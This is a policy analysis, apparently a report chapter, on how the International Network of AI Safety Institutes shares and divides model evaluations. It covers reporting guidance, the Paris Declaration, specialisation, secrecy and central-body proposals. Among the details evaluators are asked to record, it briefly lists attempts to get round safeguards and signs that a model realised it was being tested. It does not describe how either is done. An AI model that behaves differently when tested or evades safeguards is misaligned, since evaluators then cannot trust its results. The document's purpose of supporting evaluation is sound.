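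### What the Network asks evaluators to report

*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the British institute (UK AISI) in February 2026, gave the members' first joint answer as a short list of points of agreement. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, then explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat it. Evaluators should check their results for faults, estimate the uncertainty, describe each test separately and write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them. They should also consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

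The members left five questions open:

- whether every test should rest on a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm;
- what evaluators should do first when money and time are short;
- what information they should share;
- how flexible a standard report template should be;
- how to test whole systems rather than just models.

The July guidance is much more specific about how to make scores comparable. It recommends marking every model's answers the same way, so that a difference in scores doesn't come from the marking. Prompts and settings don't always have to match. If the aim is to find the most a model can do, using the same prompt for every model could be unfair to some, so evaluators should find what works for each model and document what they tried.

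The Network's guidance asks evaluators to record or report several details that the institutes in the hacking example would have needed:

- the model's version, and the company that ran it;
- the prompts and settings, including how much reasoning the model could do before answering;
- the number of attempts, and how the evaluator combined them into a score;
- whether the safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them;
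- any signs that the model realised it was in a test.

The guidance also says that evaluators should keep complete records of the model's answers and of any AI judge's decisions, but it doesn't say who else should see them.

Following the advice can make a small institute's results much less precise. If it has a benchmark of 100 tasks and reserves 25 for the final score, a model that solves 21 of them scores 84%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 94%. That is roughly twice as wide as with 100 tasks. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an institute with thousands of tasks would not have this problem. But the guidance does not specify which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize, or whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough.

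The guidance covers only automated tests of models on tasks that others have already written. It leaves out how to write new tests and interpret results. It also excludes tests of safeguards and of AI agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. These excluded tests and studies are among the institutes' most important, and are the most likely to produce details they can't publish.

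The guidance is meant for outside evaluators, so it doesn't oblige any member to share its own work. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice have a stronger reason to keep good records, because the code requires them to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies made a broader promise at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits them to publishing "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format". They also agreed to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools, risk assessments, stress-test results and "red-teaming protocols" (plans for attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The declaration recognises that the Network could help make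 methods and results more comparable.

A standard format would help with differing scoring rules if it included the number of attempts and the other details in the July guidance. But the declaration doesn't define "non-sensitive". Canada signed it four months after its institute advised evaluators not to publish anything that would help people attack a model. A detailed red-teaming protocol could easily do that, so the signatories will have to agree on how much detail to leave out.

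Published lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, including Canada and France, and says that others can still join. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. By that count, four of the Network's ten members had signed: Canada, France, Japan and Britain. But Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026), a French blog post from the same day, reports twelve countries on the French presidency's list, including Kenya but not Britain or Japan.

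None of these sources lists the United States as a signatory, although *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed, while Google, Meta and xAI did not. The repository could therefore start without the US institute, which has some of the best access to unreleased models, and without several companies that make them.

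The companies that did sign promised to support independent evaluations where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. That wording doesn't require them to relax the confidentiality terms they already have with an institute. The declaration also sets no date for the repository and doesn't say who will run it. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak.

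The institutes could still start with material they can share without a developer's permission, such as their results on open models like GLM-5.2. They could publish the number of successes on each task and the settings they used, but withhold the dangerous tasks and the records of successful attacks.

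## How could institutes with different priorities divide the work?

Sharing a test result saves work only if the institute that receives it does not run the same test. In their joint exercises, members of the Network split up the tasks within a single project. A lasting division of work would require more of them, because each institute would give up some of its own tests and depend on other members for the results.

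### When specialising saves work

An invented example shows when that would be worth doing. Institute A employs good hackers, and Institute B has good Swahili speakers. The table gives the staff-weeks each institute would need for a cyber test and for a safety test in Swahili.

| Test | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 10 | 40 |
| Swahili | 20 | 10 |

If both institutes want both results and work separately, A spends 30 staff-weeks and B spends 50, a total of 80. If each runs only the test it does better, the total falls to 20, but neither can tell whether the other has made a mistake. As a compromise, each could also repeat a quarter of the other's test. A would spend 5 staff-weeks checking the Swahili test and B would spend 10 checking the cyber test, for a total of 35. Compared with working separately, that saves 45 staff-weeks, minus the time spent arranging it.

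B gains more from this deal, since its workload falls by 30 weeks and A's by only 15. But B would also lose more if the deal ended, because it would need 40 weeks to replace A's cyber test, while A could replace B's Swahili test in 20. That would give A more bargaining power in a dispute about what to test next.

The saving shrinks if the institutes have the same skills or want different things.

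| What the institutes want | Separately | Specialising, with quarter checks | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests, with the skills above | 80 | 35 | 45 |
| Both tests, if each test takes either institute 20 weeks | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| A only the Swahili test, B only the cyber test | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| A only the cyber test, B only the Swahili test | 20 | Nothing to exchange | 0 |

If institute A wants only the cyber test and institute B wants only the Swahili one, each is already running the one test it needs in the least time. They can still share whatever both tests require. If each institute spends 4 of its 10 weeks on software for running the model, sharing one copy would cut their combined work from 20 weeks to 16.

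Institutes with different aims can sometimes still specialise. If A wants only the Swahili result and B only the cyber one, they can swap tests and save 25 weeks. But each institute would then spend most of its time on a test its own government never asked for, which a minister might find hard to defend. So specialising saves most when institutes want the same results and have different skills. When their aims differ, they will usually do better to share software, methods and access to models.

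The larger members were probably closer to the ideal case in 2024 than they are now. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes followed much the same model. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues thought a second wave might give more weight to innovation, and the American institute has since moved in that direction.

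### Four ways to divide the tests

Institutes could specialise by risk, by language or region, or by stage of the evaluation. They could also name one institute to lead each test and another to check its work.

| Division | Who gains most | Who becomes dependent | If a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| By risk | The specialist, which builds up a team and a reputation | Everyone else, for the whole of that risk | The risk may go untested until another institute hires specialists |
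| By language or region | Countries whose languages developers neglect | Members that can't run models themselves | Tests in that language stop, but the others continue |
| By stage | Small institutes that can do one step well | Everyone, on whoever has access to the model | The test stops unless someone else can do the missing step |
| Lead and checker | Members that do neither job but get a checked result | Those same members, on the pair | The checker can take over from the lead |

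Dividing the work by risk is difficult because the most serious results are the hardest to share. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggest that institutes might share methods for testing national security risks only with partners that already exchange intelligence. If France stopped testing for biological weapons because the American institute covered them, it might learn little about the American results and would no longer have the staff to run its own tests. Dividing by risk makes more sense for subjects such as fraud, where institutes can share results fairly freely.

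Languages are easier to divide because a country usually wants tests in its own languages anyway, and a bigger budget can't give British engineers native fluency in Korean. But the Network's membership leaves gaps. For example, it had no Indian institute to help with the agent tests in Telugu and Hindi.

A country that supplies only language skills can also end up depending on whoever runs the models, as Kenya did in past exercises. In their 2026 study of those exercises, Adan and colleagues propose several conditions to prevent this:

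- Each participant leads at least one type of harm or family of tasks, including the scoring.
- It gets computing power and access to the model directly, and not only through the lead institute's platform.
- The terms of access are in writing and last for several years.
- It may publish separately and keep using the tests it helped to build.

By their assessment, the agent exercise partly met the conditions on leadership and publication for Kenya. It didn't meet the condition on direct access, and the terms aren't public. Meeting these conditions would also help when a member leaves, because the others could keep running its tests. Direct access is the expensive condition, since ten institutes would each need the means to run models. The cost may be modest for small tests. Adan and colleagues mention that Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed only about 20 hours on a high-end AI chip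 for a speech recognition study. An agent that works for hours on each of hundreds of tasks would need far more chip time.

Institutes could divide the work by stage, with one writing the tasks, another running them and a third reading the records. This gives small members something useful to do. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an expert workshop at which participants suggested that institutes could evaluate models, develop standards or coordinate outside testers. A member with little computing power could coordinate the testers.

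But when institutes work in sequence, the slowest one holds up the rest, and a mistake in the tasks passes to everyone further along. The institute with access to the model can also delay or stop the whole test. The members have had more success dividing up questions of method, where no institute depends on another's work. According to the AI Security Institute, the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each wrote a paper on one of the questions that the members had left open in February 2026.

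Naming a lead and a checker takes more work than leaving each test to a single institute, but this arrangement is the least disrupted if an institute leaves. It also makes results more trustworthy, because the checker independently repeats some of the lead's work. The more it repeats, the more likely it is to find errors. Suppose a test has 40 tasks and the lead has scored four of them wrongly. If the checker repeats ten tasks chosen at random, it has about a 70% chance of hitting at least one of the four. If the lead made only one mistake, the chance is 25%. Repeating a quarter of the tasks is therefore much more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. Repetition also can't reveal what the lead forgot to test, so the checker should spend some of its time on tasks of its own.

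A reasonably skilled checker would be faster and more useful than a weak one. In the example, B needs 10 weeks to repeat a quarter of the cyber test, as long as A needs to run all of it, and B might still miss A's mistakes. For cyber tests, the obvious skilled checkers are the British and American institutes, which already have the most influence. The Network could limit their influence by having other members lead other tests. Singapore, for example, could lead tests in many languages, which it has the most experience running.

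### Can a regulator rely on a foreign adviser?

Institutes with different resources have a reason to specialise, but they may not want the same results if their aims differ. Where their powers differ, an institute may be unable to use a partner's result even if it wants to.

Suppose the British institute finds that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. The EU AI Office could use that finding to decide which model to examine next or which questions to ask the developer. A summary would be enough, and a wrong finding would waste only some staff time.

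Before fining a developer, however, the AI Office should run the decisive parts of the test itself, even though this would repeat British work. If it relied on the British results, the developer's lawyers could ask for the tasks and the test records, then argue that the British institute had used unrealistic tools or tested a different version from the one on sale in Europe. The British institute might also have promised the developer to keep those records confidential. The AI Office has the legal power to get the access it needs for its own test.

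Even the modest use of British findings could reduce Britain's early access to models, because developers may not want the results of confidential tests to reach a regulator. Adan, Guest and Araujo expect developers to prefer separate agreements with individual institutes partly for that reason. Britain could reduce this risk by sharing findings only about released models, which the AI Office can test anyway, though the Office would lose some early warning.

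The think tank CFG argues in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (September 2024) that the AI Office is an outlier and should perhaps concentrate on enforcing the law, leaving safety research to a new European institution. Part of its evidence is out of date, because the Office has grown a good deal since CFG complained that it still had no head of its AI safety unit more than 100 days after its launch. The argument for separating enforcement from research still applies, but the AI Office would then have to decide how far to rely on the new institution's tests. That would be easier than relying on Britain's, since the Office and the new institution would both work under EU law, but the developer's lawyers would still want to see the records.

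### Can a security body rely on a partner with other secrecy rules?

When the American institute runs a classified test, some of its partners can't receive the details. They might get only a short message saying whether the model crossed a danger threshold.

An institute can sensibly act on a partner's brief warning without seeing the evidence. If the warning is wrong, the institute runs a test it didn't need. Acting on an unexplained reassurance is riskier, because a mistake could leave a dangerous model in use while everyone believes that someone has checked it. Institutes could therefore agree to accept brief warnings from each other but ask for evidence before canceling their own tests.

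The American institute can read whatever a less secretive partner publishes, but it can't easily ask for the tests it most needs. A request to test whether a model helps with a particular step in making a pathogen, for example, would reveal which step worries American officials. A security body can therefore use a partner's general results, but it may still have to do its most sensitive work itself or with a few trusted allies.

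For the middle ground, Adan, Guest and Araujo suggest secure channels like those that financial intelligence units use to exchange information about money laundering, with help from the Financial Action Task Force, an international body. Such a channel can protect a message in transit, but the sender still has to trust the recipient to handle it properly.

Even close allies can't avoid depending on the United States for access to its leading models. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes a 2026 American export control action involving Anthropic's model Fable 5. The action showed allied governments that Washington could decide who had access to a leading model and cut that access off at once. More than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end, and the model later became available again. GMF also found that trust between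 American and European cyber specialists stayed strong because of their years of working together. An institute could therefore have excellent relations with its American counterpart and still suddenly lose access to a model. That is a good reason to keep some capacity for testing open models, which nobody can switch off.

### A loose network

The Network currently lets members join whatever suits them. In late 2024 Adan, Guest and Araujo described it as more a gathering of separate bodies than an organization in its own right, with no formal rules for admitting members or making decisions. They recommended working groups, some permanent and some for a single project, made up of the members with the most to contribute. They feared that without such groups, ten institutes with different interests would settle for whatever all of them could accept.

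A loose network makes it easier to accommodate different mandates. A member whose aims change can skip a project without leaving, as the United States did with the agent exercise. Before the network launched, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) urged members to set out objectives, deliverables and timelines. Members have since completed three joint exercises and a guidance document, so a loose network can produce joint work.

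No institute has to do the work that none of them wants. If all ten preferred cyber tests, all ten would run them and no one would study manipulation. A loose network also makes it easy for members to take part in joint projects without changing their main programmes, as European governments often did. A simple remedy would be a shared list of which institute covers each risk and language, with the gaps marked. The list would show ministers what is missing, though it couldn't make any institute do that work.

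### A small inner group

A few institutes could share more deeply with each other than with the rest. Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed three tiers:

- **Core members** would have an established institute. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares, so they would also need strong cybersecurity.
- **Associate members** would have newer or smaller efforts. They would join working groups and see some of the shared material, but they wouldn't vote.
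- **Observers** could include companies, universities and international organisations, and would advise on particular projects.

Tiers would also allow China to take part, either as an associate or through individual organisations as observers. One candidate was the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which built the widely used testing platform OpenCompass. Chinese involvement looks less likely now that the American mandate treats some foreign AI developers as adversaries.

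Deciding who belongs in the core is difficult. If the core had been limited to established institutes, Kenya would probably have started as an associate without a vote, although it went on to write some of the most original tasks in the agent exercise. If the core were limited to countries that trust each other with secrets, its natural members would be the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, which already share intelligence through Five Eyes. That would leave out Singapore, which helped lead all three joint exercises, and South Korea, whose institute has discussed weapons risks with the Americans in person.

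A permanent inner group would therefore be too narrow for some subjects and too wide for others. Separate small groups for subjects such as biology and cyber would fit the members' skills better. Governments are already making their own arrangements, both inside and outside the Network. In November 2026 Britain agreed to work more closely on AI security with Norway, which isn't a member, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

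### A funded secretariat

Somebody has to organise the Network's meetings, keep track of who is testing what and find a replacement when a member drops out. British and American officials did most of this at the start, and Britain is now the Network's coordinator. A paid secretariat could take over and would be less exposed to a change of government in one country.

Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested a modest version with permanent places for Britain and the United States and one to three rotating places for others. They wanted it to help members cooperate without gaining power of its own. Other possibilities were to house it in one institute, rotate it every year as the G7 does, or attach it to the OECD or the United Nations. Members would contribute voluntarily at first and perhaps later by a formula based on the size of their economies.

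That formula would be awkward for this group. The United States would owe the most because it has the largest economy, but its institute has a small budget. France belongs to the Network both in its own right and through the EU, so someone would have to make sure it didn't pay twice. European governments were reluctant to fund central staff even when the sums were small. Permanent places would also have tied the secretariat to an American institute whose mandate changed within seven months of the proposal.

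A secretariat also can't order anyone to run a test. If it noticed that no member was covering manipulation, it could only ask for a volunteer. A small budget would make it more useful, because it could pay a university or a smaller institute to do the missing work. Members would then have to agree on what counts as a gap, so their different aims would again be an issue.

### A central international body

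The most ambitious design would put some of the work in one international institution. A group of governments led by Norway and Finland raised the idea in September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluations. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

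The first list of signatories, on 21 September, had leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. A day later there were 21 countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The first list included half of the Network's members: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU.

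The call doesn't say that the new institution would test models itself. If it only set standards and checked that others followed them, the national institutes would still have to divide the testing among themselves. A body that did its own tests could save more work. Each developer would negotiate access once, and Kenya would get the same results as Britain. But every country would depend on one institution's methods, and if it missed a danger, there might be no other institute left to notice.

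A central body would also need access to models that are mostly American, and the United States opposes such a body. In November 2025 the Deccan Herald reported that Washington had rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control". In early September 2026, under American leadership, ministers from the G20 group of large economies agreed on the "Carolina Principles". TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* presents the agreement as a success for the American position. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that the principles had the full backing of the G20, including China and Russia.

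Australia, Canada, Germany and Turkey are all in the G20, so they seem to have supported both the light-touch framework and, less than three weeks later, the call for mandatory testing. The two aren't strictly contradictory, since an existing regulator could require tests. But the overlap suggests that a signature on either document is weak evidence of what a government would accept in a treaty. The United Nations process is also at an early stage. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes a meeting in Geneva that July as the first at which all UN members gathered specifically to discuss AI governance.

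### The Manchester Compact

Britain has its own proposal, which it wants the G20 to agree during its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
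- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The £500 million of new money in the announcement has to cover cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing.

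The Compact doesn't yet describe any international body. In practice, the offer of British expertise comes closest to making one institute the lead for everybody. That could help a small country quickly, and Britain has the staff to do it. Some AI developers told CFG they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work, though this evidence is anecdotal and dates from 2024. But countries that accepted the offer would depend on British priorities and on Britain's voluntary agreements with developers. They would be safer if another institute checked at least part of the work.

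No British law requires developers to let in the independent experts the Compact calls for. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament to strengthen oversight at home. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain also needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 is a better place to seek that support than the Network, because China and India are members. But Singapore and Kenya, two of Britain's partners in the joint tests, don't belong to the G20, so Britain would have to invite them separately if it wanted them to help write the standards.
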